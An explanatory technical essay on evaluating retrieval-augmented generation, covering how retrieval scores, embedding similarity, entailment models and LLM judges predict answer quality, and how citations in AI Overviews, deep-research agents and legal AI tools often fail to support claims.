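Selecting questions by top score barely helped, since a system that refused nine questions in ten would have raised its accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. With one retriever, Qwen2, the AUROC of the top score was below 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.46). Higher scores went with worse answers, so a cutoff would have withheld the better ones. Two other retrievers also had AUROCs below 0.5, but those differences could be due to chance.

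The gap was a better predictor, which fits the earlier finding that the shape of the score list is more informative about a search than its top value. Still, lowering the error rate from 36.5% to 25.9% required refusing 90% of the questions.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite order, with the top score beating NQC, a measure of spread, for every retriever. The two experiments differ in their questions, retrievers, models and methods of calculating spread, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversal. Holdcroft and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on a separate set of test questions. On this evidence, a developer should also choose the measure by testing it on a separate set.

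### When the model writes its own searches

In agentic search, the language model decides when to search, writes the query, reads the results and may search again. *Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied two such models, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on the same 3,610 questions. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned to search through training with rewards.

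The researchers compared the retrieval measures for the first query each model wrote with the quality of its final answer. The correlations ran from 0.01 to 0.25, a little lower than for ordinary RAG. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the models searched about twice per question on average and the later searches didn't count.

The number of searches also correlated with answer quality (between −0.11 and −0.32). The more often a model searched, the worse its answer tended to be. In five of the six combinations of model and retriever, this count predicted answer quality better than any of the retrieval measures.

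Hard questions need more searches whichever model answers them, so a high count is not necessarily a sign that the model recognises when it is struggling. An outside observer might have picked out the same questions as hard. Poor results can also prolong a search. Search-R1 averaged 2.5 searches per question with BM25 and reached an F1 of 0.42, compared with 2.0 searches and an F1 of 0.57 with the stronger E5 retriever.

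### Predicting whether retrieval will help

A system that can answer with or without retrieved text needs to predict retrieval gain, which is how much the text improves the answer. Retrieval gain is harder to predict than answer quality because it depends on what the model could have answered from memory. In the experiment with Llama-3-8B, the top retrieval score had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.16 with retrieval gain and 0.16 to 0.23 with answer quality.

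Dado and colleagues made retrieval gain their main target. They tested two models, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two retrievers on 3,600 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia) and HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two articles. Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with five passages. The researchers measured gain as a ratio instead of a difference:

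gain = log(quality with passages / quality without passages)

The formula adds a tiny constant to both qualities to avoid dividing by zero. If the quality doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or 0.69, and if it halves, the gain is −0.69. One drawback of using a ratio is that going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a gain of 2.3, although both answers are almost worthless.

Retrieval helped on average, but for many questions the gain was close to zero, and on HotpotQA it was negative for more than 30% of questions. To find out which signals could distinguish these cases, Dado and colleagues compared predictors across 36 combinations of model, retriever, dataset and quality measure. The table gives each predictor type's lowest and highest correlation with the actual gain.

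| Predictor | What it uses | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQC, WIG and similar formulas | Retrieval scores | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Agreement with a reranker | The original and reranked lists | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Text model without answers | Question and passages | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Drop in uncertainty | The model's token probabilities in both answers | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Internal predictor | The model's internal state before it answers | 0.35 | 0.61 |
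| Text model with answers | Question, passages and both answers | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The score-based formulas mostly stayed between 0 and 0.2. Formulas that use only the question and the collection, before any search, did even worse.

The internal predictor has the language model process the question twice, once alone and once with its five passages. A small added layer then uses the last internal state from each pass to estimate how good the answer would be. The predicted gain is the log of the ratio between the two estimates. Because the model doesn't have to write either answer, this method takes much less computation than comparing two finished answers.

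The predictor's lead over the score formulas is large, but it isn't clean evidence that the model already contained information about when retrieval would help. Dado and colleagues trained two sets of additional weights inside the model, one for each kind of input, on 24,000 questions per dataset. The original weights stayed fixed, but the added ones adapted the internal states that the predictor reads to suit the task. Ordinary probes, as Dado and colleagues point out, leave those states unchanged. They didn't test a probe of the unmodified model, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from information that was already present.

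The fairest comparison is with the text model that reads the question and passages, because it received the same amount of training for the same task. The internal predictor outperformed it in all 36 combinations. But the internal predictor runs on a model with 8 to 10 billion parameters and the text model is far smaller, so even this comparison is uneven.

The best predictor was the same kind of text model with the two finished answers added to its input. It needed no access to the language model's internals. Its highest correlation was 0.89, on a quality measure based on the cosine between the answer and the reference, and its best results on the other two measures were 0.74 and 0.70. Comparing the two finished answers therefore predicts quality better than reading the model's internal state before it has written anything. When Dado and colleagues had one of the models generate the first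 few tokens of each answer before they read its state, the internal predictor improved quickly and levelled off after about eight tokens.

The drop in uncertainty also did well in many of the combinations. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where the model's confidence had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.15 with retrieval gain, below the 0.20 to 0.22 of the combined retrieval measures. But that experiment used only the confidence of the answer written with passages, while Dado and colleagues subtracted the uncertainty of that answer from the uncertainty of the answer written from memory. Their measure has an advantage because retrieval gain also compares the two answers.

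### Relevant passages that don't help

An experiment with human judgments of relevance suggests that the weak correlations arise only partly because retrieval scores are poor at detecting relevance, so better retrievers would solve only part of the problem. In *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) used 97 web-search questions for which human assessors had graded many passages, so they could measure relevance directly instead of estimating it from scores. They summarised it as nDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list.

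On average, Llama-3-8B's answers improved by 10% to 16% over its answers from memory when it received only relevant passages, and changed by between −4% and +1% when it received only irrelevant ones. But relevance predicted the improvement on individual questions poorly. The correlation between nDCG and improvement was positive but small, and it shrank as the number of passages rose towards 15.

The exceptions were questions with highly relevant passages but little or no improvement. The researchers found no evidence of large improvements from passages with low relevance. If this holds more widely, a low score is stronger evidence that the retrieved text won't help than a high score is that it will. The experiment was small, and the researchers graded answers by their resemblance to the relevant passages rather than by whether they were correct.

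A case from a medical system shows how a relevant passage can fail to help. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a RAG system for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone without an internet connection. Two test questions were about treating the same patient, a 20-year-old in her second trimester. One used the phrase "severe nausea" and the other used the clinical term, hyperemesis gravidarum.

The first question retrieved a section on managing hyperemesis gravidarum, and the answer named specific drugs. The second retrieved the section of the same source that defines the condition, along with a study exercise in which students look up the treatment, and the answer said only that the patient would be given "an antiemetic". The definition is about as close to the topic as a passage can be, but it doesn't include the treatment a midwife would need to give.

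Ren also found that better retrieval did not lead to better answers. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, a new embedding model raised the share of retrieved passages that were relevant from 27% to 40%. The share of key facts in the answers stayed at about 12.5%, compared with 17.8% without retrieval. A redesigned prompt raised all of these results, but answering without retrieval still worked best. The system's small language model often replied too vaguely to use what it had retrieved.

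Ren tested whether a low score could be used to decide when to skip retrieval, using 300 questions and an earlier version of the system. The cosine score separated questions where retrieval helped from those where it hurt with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. In the current version, the same kind of score separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.72, so it contains some information about relevance even though it did not predict benefit in the earlier test. A perfect rule for when to skip retrieval would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%.

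In *Less is More for RAG*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected passages by their effect on the model instead of their relevance. The model drafts an answer with and without each candidate passage, and the method measures how spread out the probabilities of the leading tokens are in each draft. A passage's information gain (unrelated to WIG) is how much it reduces this spread. The method leaves out passages whose gain is below a threshold, even if none remain.

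They compared this method with ordinary reranking on 2,724 questions from Natural Questions, using BM25 to retrieve passages and putting at most five in the prompt. A cross-encoder reranker raised nDCG from 0.082 to 0.101 but left the F1 of the answers at 0.230. The new method lowered nDCG to 0.046 and raised F1 to 0.268. The contrast was similar with at most one passage, except that the reranker also raised F1, from 0.176 to 0.221. The new method raised it to 0.261.

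Song and colleagues conclude that relevance is an unreliable guide to usefulness. Their figures support this, but they also suggest a simpler explanation for much of the improvement, which is that the method often discarded every passage and left the model to answer from memory. On Natural Questions, the average prompt had 835 tokens with five passages and 216 with one, or about 155 tokens per passage and 61 for everything else. When the method could keep at most one passage, the average prompt had only 104 tokens, so about 72% of the prompts must have had no passage.

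The nDCG fell automatically in those cases because an empty list contains nothing relevant. It was already very low, so many of the discarded passages were probably useless. The experiment therefore mainly shows that supplying no passage can be better than supplying a bad one, and that the model's uncertainty can help identify bad passages.

### The limit for a perfect detector

None of these results show how much a better retrieval signal could achieve. A perfect detector of sufficient context (enough information for a definite answer) would avoid all the retriever biases described earlier. But it would still be a mediocre predictor of correct answers, as an invented example shows.

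Suppose 60 of 100 questions have sufficient context. The model answers 80% of those correctly, and 45% of the other 40, where it relies on memory, partial information or luck.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Insufficient context | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

To find the AUROC, pair each of the 66 right answers with each of the 34 wrong ones, which makes 2,244 pairs. The detector has only two outputs, so each pair has one of three results:

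- In 48 × 22 = 1,056 pairs, only the right answer has sufficient context, and the detector ranks the pair correctly.
- In 18 × 12 = 216 pairs, only the wrong answer has it, and the detector ranks the pair the wrong way round.
- In the remaining 972 pairs, both answers have it or neither does. These are ties and count as half.

The AUROC is (1,056 + 486) / 2,244, or about 0.69. A detector that makes no mistakes about the retrieved text would rank the answers wrongly or not at all in more than half of the pairs.

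Real detectors do make mistakes. If a detector has an AUROC of A for sufficient context, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, its AUROC for correct answers is:

0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (share of right answers with sufficient context − share of wrong answers with it)

In the example, the two shares are 48/66 (0.73) and 12/34 (0.35), a difference of 0.37. A fairly good detector of sufficient context, with an AUROC of 0.80, would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.61 for correct answers. By the earlier conversion, this equals a rank correlation of about 0.18, which is within the range that Tian and colleagues measured for the top score in 2026. The example's numbers are invented, so the match proves nothing, but the example shows that a correlation this low can occur without a bad retriever.

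The limit applies only to signals that carry no information beyond whether the context is sufficient. A real retrieval score may exceed the limit by also reflecting how common a subject is, and therefore how likely the model is to remember it. A score combined with a signal from the model can also exceed it.

The limit also depends on the model. With a weaker model that gets only 10% of the questions right without sufficient context, the same perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.84. With a stronger model that gets 90% right with sufficient context and 75% without, the AUROC would be 0.63. Switching to the stronger model would produce more right answers but make the detector worse at picking out the remaining wrong ones, even if the search stayed the same.

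## Does an answer that closely resembles its sources agree with them?

A retrieval score can't show whether the model then copied the right price from the right line. Some systems therefore embed the finished answer, measure its cosine similarity to each retrieved passage, and flag the answer as unsupported if no passage is close enough.

Developers often give the result a reassuring name. The clinical search system in *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis* (2026) reports a "faithfulness" score for every answer:

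faithfulness = 0.6 × highest cosine between the answer and a passage + 0.4 × word overlap

Word overlap is the number of distinct words that an answer and its sources share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) defines a similar score, "groundedness", by pairing each sentence of the answer with the most similar sentence in the sources and averaging the similarities. Both scores are based on the assumption that an answer close to its sources agrees with them.

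### One changed word

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used altered texts to test the assumption that close resemblance means agreement. One original was a physics abstract about charged particles moving past a magnesium surface. A language model wrote a near-copy that changed only "magnesium" to "beryllium", and a rewrite that kept the facts but used different, wordier sentences.

A measure of agreement should place a faithful rewrite closer to the original than a near-copy that contains a false fact. A small embedding model did the opposite in 99.6% of 8,327 sets of such texts. The near-copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, and the faithful rewrites had 0.83. The rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals, which probably explains part of the gap, but the near-copies also scored higher in the quarter of sets where the rewrites had grown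 least.

Suppose the library's price list includes the line "A replacement card costs £5 in 2026." The table shows the "faithfulness" formula applied to two answers, with Adeola's averages as the cosines.

| Answer | Cosine | Word overlap | "Faithfulness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement card costs £2 in 2026. | 0.99 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.89 |
| In 2026, you pay five pounds for a new card. | 0.83 | 4/13 = 0.31 | 0.62 |

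Any threshold that lets the correct answer through also lets the wrong one through.

An answer can closely resemble its sources and still contradict them. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) attributes this to how embedding models learn. Training gives similar embeddings to texts that share a subject, vocabulary and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" therefore score about equally well as answers to a question about Australia's capital.

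Adeola tried to correct the problem by retraining the model to rank the rewrites first. The retrained model did so in 29.4% of test cases, up from 0.4%, but it also began to treat missing facts as disagreement. On news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the original article, the cosine's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Treating missing facts as disagreement is a serious problem for RAG, where a good answer usually leaves out most of what the sources contain.

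### A threshold set to catch 95% of errors

A developer might still accept a crude measure if it caught most errors without too many false alarms. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured this trade-off for hallucinations, which in this study are answers that the retrieved documents don't support. The detector averages three scores, each of which is higher when an answer looks less supported:

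- The embedding score is 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any document.
- The entailment score comes from a model that estimates how likely it is that a statement follows from a text. It finds the best document for each sentence of the answer, takes the sentence with the weakest support, and subtracts that probability from 1.
- The word score is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

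Sinha set the threshold with conformal prediction, calibrated on known hallucinations. With about 600 hallucinations, the threshold is roughly the thirtieth-lowest of their scores, so about 95% of new hallucinations should score above it. This calibration doesn't determine how many faithful (fully supported) answers also score above it.

| Dataset | Where the errors came from | Errors caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
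|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The detector worked perfectly on swapped answers, which are easy to spot because they respond to a different question. It was far less useful on the other datasets. If 300 of 1,000 answers contained errors, then at its RAGTruth rates the detector would flag about 897 answers and leave only 103 to show users, about 17 of which would still be wrong.

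Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to judge whether HaluEval answers were faithful to their documents. It wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers and caught 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would still wrongly flag about 78% of the faithful answers at that lower catch rate.

### How much the false alarms prove

A weak signal can catch 95% of hallucinated answers only by wrongly flagging many faithful ones. Suppose the scores of faithful and hallucinated answers follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 95% of hallucinated answers, a signal with an AUROC of 0.70 would also flag 82% of faithful answers. That share would be 68% with an AUROC of 0.80 and 43% with 0.90.

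Under the same assumption, the RAGTruth result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, a weak signal similar to the estimate for the top retrieval score in the earlier tests. This estimate is very uncertain because the test included only 65 faithful answers, and the margin of error on the false-alarm rate includes values at which the signal would be no better than chance. WikiBio's 50% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90, but 92% of the 238 biographies contained hallucinations, so that figure is based on at most about 19 faithful texts.

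The judge would also look worse under the stricter requirement. If its judgments were graded scores with the same bell curves, its AUROC would be about 0.91, and catching 95% of the hallucinations would require wrongly flagging about 39% of the faithful answers. That is still much better than the embedding-based detector's result on HaluEval.

That result is worse than guessing. Flagging 67% of answers at random would catch 67% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 67% of faithful answers, rather than 78%. The way HaluEval's errors were produced may explain this. Sinha calls them real hallucinations, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, instructed ChatGPT to write false answers that sounded plausible. ChatGPT wrote two for each question and then picked the more convincing one. In their example, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70.

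The false answers in HaluEval's question set are also longer than the right ones, with an average of 66 characters compared with 14 (Friel and Sanyal, 2023, *ChainPoll*). Friel and Sanyal left the dataset out of their benchmark because a trivial rule could separate the two groups but would be useless on natural errors. Sinha's test flagged any answer that did not score below 0.06. A right answer of one or two words can hardly resemble a whole document that closely, but a longer false answer that borrows the document's wording sometimes can.

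Another embedding measure does separate HaluEval's right answers from its false ones. Marín divided the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source, so a ratio above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. The average ratio was 1.18 for right answers and 0.91 for false ones, and the mean AUROC across five embedding models was 0.805. The embeddings therefore contain some usable information, but by the bell-curve estimate, catching 95% of false answers with this measure would also mean wrongly flagging about two thirds of right ones.

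Marín doubts that detectors with high scores on HaluEval would do as well on natural errors, since they may be picking up traces of the instruction to write something false. Length may be one such trace. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple statistics about answer length often matched or beat more elaborate detectors, and that hallucinated answers tended to be longer in both HaluEval and the paper's main datasets.

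*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is better evidence because the models were not asked to make errors. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported words. Sinha used 300 of these responses. The false-alarm rate was between 86% and 89% for each family of models, which gives little support to Sinha's further claim that errors become harder for embeddings to detect as models improve. The main evidence for that claim is a comparison of GPT-3's biographies with false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request.

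One of Sinha's comparisons needs particular caution. A detector labelled "ReDeEP style" wrongly flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval. It measured how much a model attended to the document compared with its own text (attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words). The original method, from *ReDeEP* by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), combines two measurements from inside the model. The first compares each word the model writes with the parts of the source it attended to, and the second estimates how much the model's stored knowledge altered its choice of words. Sun and colleagues found that hallucinations came mostly from models losing information they had attended to. Measuring attention alone would not detect this loss, so we can conclude little about the original method from Sinha's result.

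### Short answers and long passages

Kamthan (2026) ran into the length problem in *AB-RAG* while building a system that retrieves more passages when its confidence in an answer is low. One of the system's three confidence signals was the cosine similarity between the answer and the evidence. With Claude Haiku, this signal had an AUROC of 0.353 on 200 HotpotQA questions and 0.374 on 200 TriviaQA questions, both below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to be closer to the evidence than right ones.

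Kamthan's explanation is that a two-word answer and a hundred-word passage differ so much in length and detail that the mismatch dominates their cosine similarity. Comparing the answer with only the best-matching passage raised the AUROC on HotpotQA to at most 0.398.

A mismatch alone should make the signal useless, with an AUROC near 0.5, but not reverse it. The grading may explain the reversal. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so "Wichita, Kansas" was marked wrong when the reference was "Wichita", though the longer version is probably closer to a passage about the city. Claude Haiku often gave such answers. For the two smaller models in the study, the signal had AUROCs of 0.517 and 0.568, so it was not reversed.

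Embeddings seem to work better for comparing texts of the same kind. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) has a model answer the same question several times and uses the similarity of the answers as a sign of confidence. When used to measure that similarity, embeddings detected hallucinations about as well as an entailment model. However, the method measures whether a model keeps giving the same answer, not whether a source supports it.

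Kamthan also used the variance of the reranker's scores as a signal, at first subtracting it from the confidence on the theory that widely spread scores meant uncertain retrieval. This gave an AUROC of 0.427 on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku. Adding the variance instead raised the AUROC to 0.573, because reversing a signal's direction changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A. This matches NQC, in which a wide spread is also a good sign.

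However, the right sign for a retrieval signal can apparently depend on which model writes the answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, the corrected signal had an AUROC of 0.429 on the same dataset, so the original sign would have worked better.

### Models that compare the texts directly

An entailment model reads the answer and the source together, as a cross-encoder does with a question and a passage, so it can compare the £2 in an answer with the £5 in the price list. It also estimates whether the answer follows from the source, which depends on which text is the source. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) gives an example from HHEM, a model trained to detect inconsistency between answers and sources. If the source is "I am in the United States", the answer "I am in California" scores only 0.3, because the person could be in another state. If the two sentences were swapped,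 the answer would follow from the source. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Entailment models have their own problems with RAG. Sinha's entailment score, used alone on HaluEval, wrongly flagged every faithful answer while catching 94.2% of hallucinations. Part of the reason may be that an answer such as "U.S. Highway 60" is not a statement, so it is unclear what it would mean for it to follow from a document. The tests in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* gave better results when HHEM received the question along with the source. Sinha's score also checks each sentence against only one document at a time. If one library notice lists a £5 card charge and another lists a half-price discount for students, neither alone implies that a student pays £2.50.

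A stronger combination of two entailment models reduced Sinha's false-alarm rate to 57% while catching 93.2% of the hallucinations. The bell-curve estimate puts its AUROC at about 0.82, between those of the embedding methods and the GPT-4o-mini judge.

Marín reports much worse results for an entailment model. Its AUROC was 0.536 on 212 questions with false answers that a person had made up from memory, and 0.311 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But in these tests the model was given only the question and the answer, so it could not check whether a source supported the answer. On TruthfulQA, it tended to score short, confident false answers higher than longer, more careful true ones.

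A language-model judge can also connect facts from several passages and do simple arithmetic. Sinha's judge received the document and the answer and replied with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination". Friel and Sanyal prompt the judge to reason step by step, typically run the prompt five times, and use the share of "yes" verdicts as the score. With GPT-3.5, their method averaged an AUROC of 0.781 across four datasets, two of which tested consistency with supplied documents.

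Judges make mistakes too, and their accuracy can depend on the length of the answer. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge's AUROC ranged from 0.894 to 0.968 across four length groups, and was 0.803 for the longest tenth of outputs, though that group had only 31 examples. RAGAS, a widely used tool, splits an answer into separate statements before checking them. According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), RAGAS sometimes finds no statements in a very short answer and returns no score.

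### Supported answers and true answers

Even a judge that could perfectly tell whether sources support an answer would sometimes reject correct answers. Friel and Sanyal had GPT-4 check NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, and it marked 12% of the official answers as hallucinated. On inspection, they found that the summaries supplied as sources often didn't contain the answer. GPT-4 may have been right that the summaries didn't support those answers, even if the answers were correct.

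Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish between contradicting a source and adding something it doesn't mention. Niu and colleagues found that additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering. They counted an addition as a hallucination even if it might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its listing doesn't say so.

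This strict rule suits a system that should answer only from its documents, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In the library example, answering "Lima" to the question about Peru's capital would count as a hallucination, because no notice mentions Peru. The £2 card charge, copied correctly from the 2019 notice, would count as fully supported.

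## Do citations show that an answer is right?

The wrong answer about the library's card charge could also come with a citation. A reader who follows the marker in "£2 [1]" to the 2019 notice will find the same figure there, and may then trust the answer more.

### Four properties of a cited claim

A citation can seem to promise up to four things:

- **Coverage:** the claim has a citation.
- **Support:** the cited source backs the claim.
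- **Truth:** what the source states is true and current.
- **Use:** the model relied on that source when it produced the claim.

Suppose a reader asks the library's system how to replace a lost card, and it answers: "A replacement card costs £2 [1]. The desk is open on Sundays from 10 to 4 [2]. You will need proof of address [3]." Source 1 is the 2019 notice, and source 2 is the current list of opening hours. Source 3 is an accurate notice about room hire that doesn't mention cards. The model copied the Sunday hours from a poster it didn't cite. It took the rule about proof of address, which happens to apply here too, from what it had learned about other libraries.

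| Claim | Coverage | Support | Truth of the source | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card costs £2 | Yes | Yes | No, out of date | Yes |
| Open Sundays, 10 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, copied from the poster |
| Proof of address needed | Yes | No | Yes | No, from memory |

Citation coverage is 100% because all three claims have citations. Citation support is two out of three because the source cited for the true claim about proof of address doesn't support it. The false claim counts as supported because its source agrees with it.

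A reader can check coverage by looking at the answer, and support by opening the sources. Checking truth takes outside information, such as the current price list. A reader can't see whether the model used the sources, so researchers have to test that with experiments on the model.

### How researchers measure support

The standard measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 queries to four search engines that wrote cited answers, and had people compare each sentence with the pages it cited. They reported two figures:

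- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Recall combines coverage and support, because a statement without a citation counts as unsupported. In the library's answer, precision and recall are both two thirds. If the model had left out the marker [3], precision would have been 100% and recall would not have changed.

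Across the four engines, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Raters also scored how helpful each answer seemed. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest helpfulness rating, while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest rating. The correlation between precision and helpfulness was −0.96, though four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources. The citations supported those sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question. The study did not grade whether statements were true, and Liu and colleagues stress that a verifiable statement isn't necessarily factual.

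*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a widely reused benchmark that automates the measurement. An entailment model reads all the passages cited for a statement together and judges whether the statement follows from them. ALCE grades correctness separately, so it can show whether citation support and correctness rise and fall together. These results are for a 2023 version of ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions, where correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

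| Method | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from five retrieved passages | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Best-supported of four such answers | 40.2 | 84.8 |
| Answer from memory, with citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 |

In the last method, called post-hoc citation, the model answered without any documents, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Correctness was only about two points lower than when the model was given retrieved passages before answering, but citation recall was 47 points lower.

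The middle row is a more direct test of whether support is a sign of correctness. The researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. If better-supported answers were more often right, this should have raised correctness, but correctness did not change. The test only compares answers to the same question, so support could still help separate questions a system answers well from those it answers badly.

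A system can also easily get high citation scores without answering well. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage as the answer and cited that passage, the citation scores were almost perfect but correctness was low.

### Google's AI Overviews

The four engines in the 2023 study are now mainly of historical interest. More recent figures come from an audit of AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows above its search results. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, did the audit at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. One language model graded the answers, and another compared every claim with the text Google linked to.

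According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, accuracy and support moved in opposite directions:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews whose sources did not fully support them | 37% | 56% |

In February, 39% of overviews were correct and fully supported, about 52% were correct but not fully supported, and about 9% were wrong.

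We can use these figures to calculate the highest AUROC that full support could achieve as a signal of correctness. Suppose none of the 9 wrong overviews had full support. Pairing each of the 91 right overviews with each of the 9 wrong ones makes 819 pairs. In 351 of them (39 × 9), only the right overview has full support. The other 468 are ties and count as half, so the AUROC is (351 + 234) / 819, or 0.71. It would be lower if any wrong overviews were fully supported. A system that showed only fully supported overviews would withhold 52 right overviews to stop at most 9 wrong ones.

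The two grades cover different things, which accounts for part of the gap. An overview was correct if it answered the question, but it was fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it. A correct date followed by one unsupported detail would fail the second test. Oumi also compared claims with the fragments that Google linked to, so support elsewhere on the same page didn't count. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for.

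Answers with citations can fail in different ways. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 and linked to three pages, but the museum opened in 1986. One page gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both 1986 and 1987. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

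In a third case, a BBC podcast host named Thomas Germain published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in which he ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him the top hot-dog-eating technology journalist and cited his win. The post supported Google's answer, and Google had evidently used it, but the post was false.

### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents run many searches and write long reports with dozens of citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. Some reports had citations almost throughout but still made many statements that their listed sources did not support.

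Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, whose 100 tasks come from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tasks and grading methods differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

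Some citations have links that don't work, so readers can't follow them to check whether the source supports the claim. *ReportBench* (2025) describes one in a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro, attached to a plausible sentence about counting bus passengers from video.

### Real cases cited for false claims

Lawyers especially need sound citations, and companies have advertised RAG as the way to provide them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, and graded the answers by hand. A second grading of 48 answers agreed with the first in 85% of cases.

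An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim it was cited for. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers that didn't cite sources for their main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

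Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers than Lexis+ AI, although the two appear equally reliable in the last column. Nearly half of its complete answers (17 out of 37) were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the state's Supreme Court struck that law down. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a real case by another judge. LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the cited decision to notice them.

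Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations in a second step and left out any case that Westlaw's database marked as no longer good law. If so, the missing citation was a warning sign, but the reader had no link that would reveal the problem.

The hallucination rates combine false answers with correct answers that cite the wrong source, so they don't show how common each was. The rates are also for products from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

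### Medical answers and the choice of source

SourceCheckup is a method for testing whether cited sources support a model's medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in these tests, an answer could have working links and still not be fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

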